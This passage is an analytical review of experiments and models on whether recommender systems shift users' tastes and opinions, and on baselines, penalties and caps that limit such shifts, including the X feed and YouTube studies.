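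*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose preferences can change. A language model played each of 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. In each of 15 rounds, it chose one of five recommended products for each buyer, and the recommender then retrained. After every five rounds, the language model rewrote its description of the buyer's tastes based on the choices so far.

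In most cases, the range of product categories each buyer saw narrowed. For office products, the average overlap between two buyers' lists reached 0.223 under SASRec, a standard recommender that scores products individually. It was 0.064 under OneRec, which generates a code for the next product piece by piece. Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two.

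Toys were an exception to the narrowing. Under OneRec, the variety of detailed categories in each buyer's list stayed about 50% above its first-round level. The overlap between buyers rose from 0.048 to 0.103 by the fourth round, then fell back to 0.057.

Yang and colleagues required the simulated buyers to choose something in every round. Because the buyers could not ignore all five products, the simulation leaves out the reaction that, in Jiang and colleagues' model, lowers a user's interest.

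## What experiments with people and platforms show

Simulated users react as their programmers decide, so only experiments with real people can show whether recommendations change tastes. These experiments have found that recommendations easily change what people watch. It is much harder to show that recommendations change what people like, because most platforms record only users' reactions to items the recommender chose.

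### How to recognise a change of taste

Suppose the audio service promotes podcasts for two months, and podcasts then receive a larger share of all likes. Part of the rise occurs because showing more podcasts to the same audience produces more podcast likes. Dividing likes by showings removes this effect. If the like rate for podcasts has also risen, the cause could be changed tastes, a changed audience or better knowledge.

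The service can separate these explanations by promoting podcasts only to a randomly chosen half of its users, so that a hit podcast or a change of season affects both halves equally. At the end, it can show everyone the same test items, such as three podcasts and three playlists chosen in advance. Better knowledge of users helps a recommender pick suitable items, but it can't make anyone like a given podcast more.

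The service also has to keep track of users who leave. Suppose each half starts with 500 podcast fans, who like the test podcasts 90% of the time, and 500 music fans, who like them 20% of the time. The average like rate is 55% in both halves. If the promotion drives away 200 music fans, the average among the remaining 800 users is 64%, although nobody's taste has changed. The average across all 1,000 users, including those who left, would still be 55% if the service surveyed them.

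The table shows which comparisons between the two halves would reveal a difference under each explanation.

| Like rate compared | Changed tastes | Changed audience | Better knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended podcasts, remaining users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test podcasts, remaining users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test podcasts, everyone assigned at the start | Yes | No | No |

A difference in the last row could still be temporary. People who hear too many podcasts in one week may rate them poorly but recover by the next month, so the service should repeat the test some time after the promotion ends.

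### Ratings that changed within half an hour

The comics experiment of Liu and colleagues meets most of these conditions. Of the 360 people who completed it, 316 passed the attention checks, but most of them chose comics themselves or received them from a bandit algorithm. The comparison of fixed orders involves only 78 people. Of these, 40 read the five series in rotation, and 38 read ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so these served as fixed test items, and no algorithm was learning from their ratings.

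People rated a series of liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher on the nine-point scale when they saw it in rotation than when they saw it in a block (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84). The gap was 0.45 points for conservative cartoons and 0.29 for family comics. For the other two series, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The interval is probably too narrow. Liu and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual ratings as if they were independent, but each participant gave ten ratings per series, and some people rate everything highly. Judging by the reported ranges, participants' average scores over all 50 comics had a standard deviation of about one point. If their averages for the liberal cartoons varied as much, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.1.

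The average gap also combines opposite reactions. In rotation, the liberal cartoons scored 1.5 points higher among people who did not read comics daily, but 0.7 points lower among daily readers. The same split appeared in all five series, although each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people per order. Repetition seems to have put off casual readers and pleased daily readers. A model in which exposure always strengthens interest, or always weakens it, would mispredict how one of these groups reacts.

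For the casual readers, boredom is the simplest explanation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely read 50 comics in a row. The block order also showed each series in a single stretch, so tiredness near the end of the session would have affected only some of the series. Participants did not rate comics again on a later day, so the experiment cannot show whether any change outlasted the session.

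Readers were randomly assigned to orders fixed in advance, so a changed audience and better knowledge are poor explanations of the result. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people's reactions depend on what they have just seen, whereas the urn models assume fixed like rates. But it is weak evidence of a lasting change of taste. Liu and colleagues chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them, and they expected that recommendations might have much less effect in an area like music.

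### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly reminders, most under 30 seconds long. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others, all of whom had used the app on the campaign's first day.

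The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. While it ran, users assigned to the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. The next table shows how long the difference lasted. It uses weekly totals, so its figures for the campaign week differ slightly.

| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
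| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No detectable difference |

The late-night result is unlikely to be due to chance. The daily analysis seems to treat each user's eight days as independent, which would exaggerate its precision. But in the weekly analysis, where each user counts once, the late-night effect during the campaign is still 15 times its standard error. The evidence for an effect on total use is weaker. The estimated effect is about five times its standard error in the campaign week and only about twice in the following weeks.

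The effect is surprisingly large for such a small intervention. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, and the boost produced at most one showing per user. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so even for someone who received a reminder, the boost changed only about one in 3,200 recommendations over the eight days.

If the whole difference between the groups came from the additional 16.2% who received a reminder, the average effect on those people was about six times that difference. Luo and colleagues estimate this effect at 13.5% more total use and 93% more late-night use. For someone who uses the app for the typical 1.8 hours a day, 13.5% is about 15 minutes.

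The 93% figure overstates the relative change because it compares the extra viewing with average late-night use among all users. About a third of them never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, so the boost could not reach them. Measured against the average for the other two thirds, the increase is about 60%. It would be smaller still if the people who received a reminder already used the app at night more than most. Even a 60% increase is a lot to attribute to one short clip.

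The reminder may have worked as intended for some people. Among users with no late-night use in the week before the campaign, the boosted group spent about 2% less time on the app at night than the control group, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

#### Did the recommender discover tastes or create them?

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender discovered tastes users already had. In their model, a user's liking for celebrity content is a fixed number between 0 and 1, which the platform estimates. Updating the feed is costly, so the platform does it only when new data move the estimate by more than a threshold.

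Suppose the true value is 0.6, the estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. The recommender rarely shows this user celebrities, so it collects little useful data, and the estimate might rise only to 0.24. That rise is below the threshold, so the feed stays the same. A boosted clip produces better data, which might raise the estimate to 0.4. The platform then updates the feed, and the change remains after the boost ends.

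Some of the results fit this account. The mix of recommended videos changed, and the change lasted at least eight weeks. Categories that often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans before the campaign tended to gain the most. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, stayed the same. This counts against the idea that the celebrities made people like the platform as a whole more.

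However, celebrity entertainment, the category that the campaign promoted, gained very little. It made up 2.03% of recommendations in the control group, compared with about 2.06% in the boosted group during the campaign and 2.04% over the next eight weeks. Games gained much more, from 3.92% to about 4.07%. If the recommender had detected a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have had one of the largest gains.

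More late-night viewing could have changed the feed by itself. The recommender uses the time of day, and people awake at 3 a.m. may watch more games and anime than people at breakfast. Users who stayed up later would then receive more of both, even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them.

Luo and colleagues also found that people watched a larger fraction of recommended videos in almost every category, and that the increase had no clear relation to how closely a category was linked to celebrities. They conclude that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category, and that advertising by celebrities is unlikely to be the main cause. But the same pattern would appear if people had become more willing to watch anything late at night.

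Luo and colleagues' model predicts a larger effect where the recommender has more to learn. They expected this to be true of users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. When they divided users into five groups by earlier exposure, the celebrity share of recommendations rose most in the second and third groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%. In the other three groups, the change was between −0.1% and 0.6%. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so this pattern adds little support for the prediction.

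The timing of the extra use also fits more than one explanation. Seven and eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still about 4% higher, but total use no longer differed detectably. Users may have formed a habit of watching videos in bed, or the recommender may have learned something specific to the night. Better general knowledge of users' tastes should have raised use at all hours.

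Luo and colleagues followed the same 200,000 users throughout, so a change in audience cannot explain the results. Better knowledge is a plausible explanation, but so is a change in habits or tastes. Their model cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations because it assumes fixed tastes, and the experiment did not include a survey of what users liked.

The platform could have tested the two explanations by freezing the recommender's model of a random half of the users in each group just before the campaign. If the boosted group's extra use lasted only where the recommender could keep learning, a better model of those users would be the likely cause. If the extra use lasted equally long with a frozen model, the users must have changed.

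### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

People can change what they watch with almost no change in their opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos on gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people in the United States for four experiments.

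In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about one of the two policies and returned about a week later to watch videos. After the first video, they chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video in the slanted version, and two did in the balanced version. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered the policy questions again. Everyone answered the same questions whatever they had watched, so the questions served as fixed test items.

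Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Random clicking would have shifted choices by about 12 points, because the slanted lists contained more videos from one side. An operator who looked only at the viewing log might conclude that people's tastes had become more one-sided.

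Opinions hardly changed. Liu, Hu and colleagues combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Their first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, but most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

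The measure of opinion seems to have been sensitive enough to detect persuasion, despite the null results. Moderates were also randomly assigned a liberal or conservative first video, and the estimated effects of that assignment were two or three times as large as the smallest effect of slanted recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. The videos people saw could therefore change their opinions, but a moderate change in the mix of recommendations had little further effect.

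In the fourth experiment, the 1,032 participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence that became more extreme, while others watched one that stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions about the minimum wage. Nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something new, but the type of sequence did not detectably affect how much they reported learning.

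Five videos may be too few to reveal a slow drift. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, 500 showings raise one listener's click rate from 73% to 99%, but the first five raise it by about half a percentage point. Liu, Hu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

Their recommendations also depended on the video a participant had just watched, not on the participant's longer history. The experiments therefore test how slanted recommendations affect people, but not the other half of the feedback loop, in which the recommender learns from people's reactions.

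Other researchers have studied the recommender's part with automated accounts. These accounts have no tastes that could change, so any change in their recommendations must come from the recommender. Liu, Hu and colleagues describe one such test, in which accounts imitated the browsing histories of real users. When an account with a history of extremist videos switched to moderate ones, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the earlier history. If this is typical, a lasting shift on YouTube would have to be mainly a change in the users.

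In a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, nudges led participants to watch more balanced news but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that a real recommender changed people's opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2023, the researchers paid American users of the social network X to use one of its two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed selects and reorders posts, including some from accounts the user does not follow. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

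About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives some of the results from the end of the experiment.

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
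| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of policy questions and current events. Switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other.

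The recommender getting to know users better cannot explain different answers to the same survey questions. Dropout is also an unlikely cause. The dropout rate was 22.7% among people who had to change feeds and 20.9% among the others, and the results held up when Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted them.

Another comparison separated users' own choices from the algorithm's. The content of a chronological feed depends only on which accounts a person follows and what those accounts post. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. Among people who had originally used the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those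 who had not, an increase of 60%. Those who switched had changed whom they followed, which affected what they would see even without the algorithm. The sample was small, since only 599 people ran the extension during the final survey.

Following a new account does not prove that a person's tastes have changed, because the algorithm may have shown them an account they would have liked anyway. That explanation works less well for the change in political opinions, although an opinion about the war in Ukraine is different from a liking for posts about it. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence than the others that people changed, but the changes were in their opinions and the accounts they chose to follow, which are only partly comparable to like rates.

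#### Why switching off had no effect

The urn model does not readily explain why switching to the algorithmic feed had an effect but switching from it to the chronological feed did not. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm had opinions similar to those of its long-standing users. In an urn, if a policy moves the population this far in seven weeks, reversing it would normally move the population noticeably back. The return could be much slower if the chronological feed had much lower switching rates, but the experiment did not measure them.

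Gauthier and colleagues propose a mechanism that is not in the urn model: the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, and posts from those accounts keep appearing after the algorithm is turned off. This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which tested only removing the algorithm, found no political effects.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. Choosing X's chronological feed takes some effort, and people who make that effort may respond differently to the same posts. The results were similar after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. They also did not survey the participants again after the study, so they could not check whether the opinions of people who had switched the algorithm on changed back. Their case for lasting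 effects therefore depends on the people who switched it off.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* describes an experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), that used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down in people's feeds. Moving these posts changed how people felt about the parties, but switching the whole algorithm on or off did not. Changing feeds directly can show that exposure affects attitudes, but it does not test whether an algorithm that learns from users' reactions would have produced the same exposure.

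### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tests the urn model's assumption that disliking one arm moves a user towards the other. Liu, Hu and colleagues recorded likes and dislikes, but treated them as results of the recommendations, not as causes of later opinions. Comparing people who disliked a video with people who liked it would not be enough to test the assumption, because someone who dislikes a video in favour of gun rights probably opposed gun rights already.

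A proper test would have to vary the dislikes at random. For example, the audio service could give some podcast fans a dull podcast and others a good one, then ask both groups to rate the same test podcasts and playlists. Under the constant-influence urn model, the group given the dull podcast should like podcasts less and music more. Under the model of Jiang and colleagues, that group's interest in podcasts should fall while its interest in music stays the same. If people just get fed up with the service, both ratings should fall.

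The prediction about music would be much harder to test than the one about podcasts. Suppose that everyone dislikes the dull podcast, nobody dislikes the good one, and each dislike turns one podcast fan in ten into a music fan. With the audio service's usual like rates, the group given the dull podcast would like 83% of test podcasts instead of 90%, and 42% of test playlists instead of 40%. If each person rated one podcast and one playlist, about 400 people per group would normally be enough to detect the fall for podcasts, but detecting the rise for music would take about 9,500 per group. A small experiment could therefore confirm that dislikes make people like an arm less without showing whether they also make people like its rival more.

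It is also unclear whether reactions lose influence as a platform's history grows. The late-night effect of the sleep reminders faded over eight weeks, but this doesn't show whether a later intervention would have had a smaller effect. To distinguish decreasing from constant influence, researchers would need to repeat the same intervention at different stages of a platform's life. Comparing new users with long-standing ones on a single platform would not be enough, because in the urn model the effect of a reaction depends on the platform's whole history.

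Experiments that assign individuals to groups also cannot test whether one user's reaction affects who arrives next, as it does in the urn model. Luo and colleagues followed existing users, so they could not tell whether the campaign attracted more night owls to the platform. To measure this, researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns or regions and survey the tastes of people who join in each. They would need to survey newcomers before the first recommendation, since the service might influence their answers after that.

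## Measuring and limiting unwanted shifts

Almost any policy moves the population in some direction, so an operator can't avoid influence just by meaning well. It can work out how far a policy would move the population compared with some alternative, and then decide whether that is too far. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, which is the policy or situation to compare with.
2. Estimate the type-1 share under the planned policy and under the baseline. The difference is the induced shift.
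3. Decide whether a shift of that size and direction is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, restrict the policy.

### The induced shift in the audio service

With like rates of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, random recommendations give switching rates of d1 = (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25 and d2 = (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.30. The long-run share of podcast fans is then 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. Personalised recommendations lead to a share of 80%, so their induced shift is about 25 percentage points.

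The shift also depends on when the operator measures it. In a growing urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour, the difference between the two policies is about 7 points after 100 visits and 18 points after 1,000.

A service that has always personalised its recommendations can't do this calculation, because it has never shown music to podcast fans or podcasts to music fans. It first needs to recommend some items at random, as the explore-then-commit algorithm of Nadkarni and colleagues does.

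Small errors in these rates substantially change the predicted share of podcast fans. If podcast fans liked podcasts 85% of the time instead of 90%, personalising would lead to a share of 73% instead of 80%. With 100 reactions from each type to its favourite arm, the predicted share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The assumed effect of a dislike matters even more. If only likes added balls to the growing urn, random recommendations would lead to 54% podcast fans and personalised ones would eventually lead to 100%. The induced shift would be 46 points instead of 25, with the same like rates.

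### What it costs to hold the mix

Suppose the operator wants to keep the audience evenly split. The flows between the two types must then be equal, so d1 = d2, or

0.4 − 0.3p = 0.2 + 0.2q.

Of the policies that satisfy this equation, the one with p = 0 and q = 1 gets the most likes. It shows everyone music and gets 50 likes per 100 recommendations, compared with 84 under the personalising policy.

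Of the 34 lost likes, 9 are due to the change in audience mix, since an evenly split audience would give only 75 likes even if everyone saw their favourite. The other 25 are due to worse recommendations for podcast fans, whose like rate falls from 90% to 40%. Music fans still see music and like it 60% of the time.

A looser limit reduces likes by less. The table shows the policy that gets the most likes under each of several limits on the long-run share. In every row, music fans always see music.

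| Highest type-1 share allowed | Chance that a podcast fan sees podcasts (p) | Podcast fans' like rate | Likes per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40% | 50 |
| 55% (same as random) | 0.22 | 51% | 55 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 62% | 61 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 71% | 67 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 78% | 73 |
| 80% (no limit needed) | 1 | 90% | 84 |

A recommender that keeps the share of podcast fans exactly at the random baseline does hardly better than recommending at random, which gets 54 likes per 100 recommendations. Each additional percentage point of podcast fans above that baseline brings about 1.1 more likes per 100 recommendations.

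Because this exchange rate is constant, a penalty behaves differently from a limit. Suppose the operator subtracts a fixed number of likes for each point of induced shift. Personalising is still the best policy if the penalty is below 1.1 likes per point, but the best policy switches straight to the baseline once the penalty is above 1.1. A penalty on the square of the shift would allow results in between.

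Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a similar trade-off between clicks and users' tendency to consume harmful content. They look for the best policy once users' interests have stopped changing, which corresponds to the long-run share here. In a film-recommendation simulation that started from real data, their policies did better than simpler ones on clicks and harm together. Reducing harm is a clearer reason to accept fewer clicks than a preference for music over podcasts is.

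### Why no baseline is neutral

The figure of 25 points depends on the comparison with random recommendations. Other baselines give different answers for the same personalising policy.

| Baseline | Type-1 share | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| The audience at the start | 50% | 30 points |
| Random choice between the two arms | 55% | 25 points |
| Random choice from a catalogue that is 80% podcasts | 60% | 20 points |
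| Podcasts for everyone | 67% | 13 points |
| Today's audience, after years of personalising | 80% | 0 points |

People's tastes change even without a recommender, so measuring shifts against the starting audience would count some changes that the service didn't cause. Using today's audience as the baseline would leave out all the influence the service has already had.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues defined a policy as influencing people if their preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define for a home page, which has to list items in some order. Listing the newest items first favours whoever publishes most often, and listing the most popular first favours items that are already popular.

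Random recommendations don't respond to the user, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random.

 The result also depends on the catalogue, so a producer that uploads thousands of podcasts would change the "neutral" outcome without touching the recommender.

### Learning a model of taste change from logs

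Real services have no table of like rates and switching rules. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed using records of what users saw and chose to learn how tastes change, so that an operator could estimate a policy's effect before launching it.

A neural network estimates a user's current tastes from the user's record. An assumed choice rule turns those tastes into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the log. To test a new policy, the operator simulates it step by step. At each step, the policy makes recommendations, the model predicts a choice, and the operator adds both to the simulated user's record for the next step.

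The operator then compares the simulated changes with "safe shifts", changes it is willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues used two: no change from the user's initial tastes, and the change that random recommendations would cause. Ideally, they would have used the tastes of people who could consider all the content themselves, but no such data exist, so they used random recommendations as an approximation.

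The distance from a safe shift is the difference between how much users enjoy their current choices and how much they would have enjoyed them with the safe tastes. Suppose a listener has become a podcast fan but would have been a music fan under random recommendations. The listener likes 90% of the podcasts on offer and would otherwise have liked 20%, a difference of 0.7 likes per recommendation. If a quarter of the audience is in this position and the rest are unaffected, the average distance is about 0.18.

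#### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees. Their choices were easier to predict near 80 degrees and easiest near 270, so a recommender could get more engagement at those angles. Random recommendations moved many users towards 80 degrees, while a policy trained on long-term engagement gathered them near 270. A policy trained only on immediate engagement had the same effect to a lesser degree.

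The reward for the penalised policies gave equal weight to engagement judged by users' current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The table gives total engagement by each standard.

| Policy | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
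| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy without a penalty got the most engagement, but what users ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced current engagement by 30%, which the paper calls slight. The penalised policy leads in the last column partly because it was trained to maximise exactly that sum.

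These policies trained on the true rules of the simulation. When Carroll and colleagues trained policies on the learned model instead, the penalised long-horizon policy still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value. An operator could therefore have used the learned model to tell which policy was safer, but might have approved the harmful one if it accepted every policy above a fixed score.

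#### The assumed rule of choice

The method depends on knowing how tastes lead to choices. Suppose a listener who is offered a podcast and a playlist picks the podcast 70% of the time. The listener may have a mild preference and choose consistently, or a strong preference and choose erratically. If the figure later rises to 80%, either the taste or the consistency may have changed, and it is impossible to tell which from the log alone.

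Carroll and colleagues tested the method with a somewhat wrong assumption about users' consistency, and its estimates remained close to the best possible. Larger errors in the assumption made the estimates worse. A wrong rule for how users' tastes lead to choices also predicted those choices less well, so an operator could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. This comparison can't identify the right rule when two rules predict the same choices from different tastes.

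The simulation also required users to pick something from every list, and Carroll and colleagues designed it to reward manipulation. It shows that the method can work under favourable conditions, but it does not measure how large such shifts are on real platforms.

### A cap on total influence and influence per step

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a firm limit instead of a penalty. They compare a policy π with a baseline policy π0 and define the influence at step t as

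Δ(t) = d(average preferences under π at step t, average preferences under π0 at step t),

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every step.

B is the limit on total influence, and δmax is the limit on influence at any one step. In the two-type model, Δ(t) is the induced shift after t visits.

Suppose the audio service personalises for a constant-influence urn of 100 balls that starts with an even split. Measured against random recommendations, the induced shift is about 1 point after 10 visits, 10 points after 100 and 25 points in the long run. If δmax is 10 points, the service would have to change its policy after about 100 visits.

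Kanwal and Tran describe δmax as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap. To limit speed, it would have to limit the difference between Δ(t) and Δ(t − 1). In this example, the gap never grows by more than 0.125 points per visit, so a speed limit of 0.2 points per visit would never take effect, even though the audience would end up 25 points from the baseline.

The budget has the opposite problem. A service that holds its audience steady at 10 points above the baseline uses up 10 points of the budget at every visit. A budget of 5,000 points would run out after 500 visits, even though the audience was no longer changing. With any fixed budget, a service with no planned end eventually has to return its audience to the baseline.

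Averages can also hide large changes. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a neutral listener who keeps getting podcasts ends up either loving or avoiding them, with equal probability. The average is still zero, the same as if the listener had never seen a podcast, so the formula would show no influence. A distance between whole distributions of preferences would detect the change.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the distance or either limit. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They report no experiments, and there seems to be no published test of the cap. The closest evidence is the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, which tested a penalty rather than a cap.

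### What other measures do

Training a recommender to count only the next like removes its incentive to convert users, but does not stop the drift. In the audio service, such a recommender personalises, so the full shift of 25 points remains. The measure helps more with rates of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, where a system that maximises long-run likes would show everyone podcasts. In that case, it reduces the induced shift from 21 points to 11.

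Exploration changes p and q, so it also shifts the mix. If the audio service makes 10% of its recommendations at random and personalises the rest, the long-run share falls from 80% to 77%, and likes fall from 84 to 81 per 100. To bring the share down to 65%, the service would have to make 57% of its recommendations at random. It would then get 66 likes per 100, one fewer than the best policy with the same share, with the loss spread over both types.

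More exploration always brings this population closer to the random baseline, but not necessarily closer to an even split. For example, with rates of 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, personalising leads to 57% type-1 users, while random recommendations lead to 71%.

Deliberate variety has a similar drawback in models of opinion. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated a recommender with an adjustable amount of variety. Users' opinions moved to the extremes when there was no variety, but some variety kept opinions fluctuating and made the gap between groups smaller. Across 200 simulations, they found a trade-off between engagement and polarisation. They assume that people engage only with content they agree with, but note that real users also engage with things that offend them. If anger drives much of the engagement, the trade-off could be quite different.

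The audio service could also find better music. If music fans liked music 90% of the time instead of 60%, personalising would keep the audience evenly split and get 90 likes per 100 recommendations. This is the only measure here that both reduces the drift and pleases users more, although a service can't always improve its catalogue that much. With the better music, random recommendations would lead to 37.5% podcast fans, so measured against that baseline, the even split would still be a shift of 12.5 points.

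### When is a change of taste legitimate?

All these measures treat a shift as undesirable, but some people want their tastes to change. Ashton and Franklin criticise the random baseline for this reason. They argue that the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to learn users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. Someone else may dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them, and would welcome a shift caused by a recommender that helped them do so.

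Clicks are poor evidence of what users would choose with better information, more options and enough self-control. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes such choices from the ones people make among the options they notice. For example, many users complain about outrage online and still engage with it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent before making a recommendation that is likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. A service could also show users its estimate of their tastes and let them correct it. Both ideas require predicting how the service will influence users, which is the difficult part.

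Others doubt that people have settled wishes for a recommender to consult. Kanwal and Tran draw on long-standing psychological research to argue that people form preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others, and that even asking about a preference can shape it. On this view, no life is free of influence and could serve as a standard, and a cap on how far preferences may shift from where they would be without intervention can protect a bad situation. They acknowledge that this no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing tastes reflect addiction or discrimination.

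Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, accepts part of each position. He holds that people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, and that current recommenders hinder this by relying on uninformative behaviour. He adds that people also discover and form those desires with others' help. In his example, a lawyer realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Brown thinks recommendations can prompt the same kind of question if users can control them and learn why they were made.

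The two sides disagree most sharply about whether to rely on a person's approval from before or after their tastes change. A music fan who would like only 20% of podcasts might refuse to become a podcast fan, but might be glad of the change once they like 90% of them. Asking beforehand can lock people into their present tastes. If they are asked afterwards, a successful change will already have created the tastes they use to judge it. Kanwal and Tran include a requirement of reflective approval but judge it by the person's tastes at the end, so it offers little protection without the cap.

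In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't favour either self. A policy passes only if it does at least as well as inaction when judged by every set of tastes the person could come to have. Suppose random recommendations stand in for inaction in the audio service. Each additional podcast improves the results by a podcast fan's tastes and worsens them by a music fan's, so only policies that show podcasts on exactly half of all visits can pass. Personalising fails because it shows podcasts 80% of the time, and a music fan would like only 28% of its recommendations, compared with 40% of random ones.

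The test tightly restricts what the service shows, but it doesn't prevent the audience from shifting. One passing policy always shows music to music fans and shows podcasts to podcast fans 73% of the time. It gets 71 likes per 100 recommendations and leads to an audience with 69% podcast fans, 14 points above the random baseline.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate, because we may reverse our judgement when the same numbers describe a different situation. The audio service's four like rates could equally describe people who learn to enjoy vegetables or people who get hooked on gambling.

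A cap could count only the changes users didn't ask for. If listeners who had asked for help getting into podcasts accounted for 16 of the 25 points, the remaining 9 would fit under a cap of 10, and the service could personalise freely. The operator would then have a reason to encourage such requests. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that their own proposal has this weakness, since a recommender could first change what users want to like and then, with their permission, change what they like.
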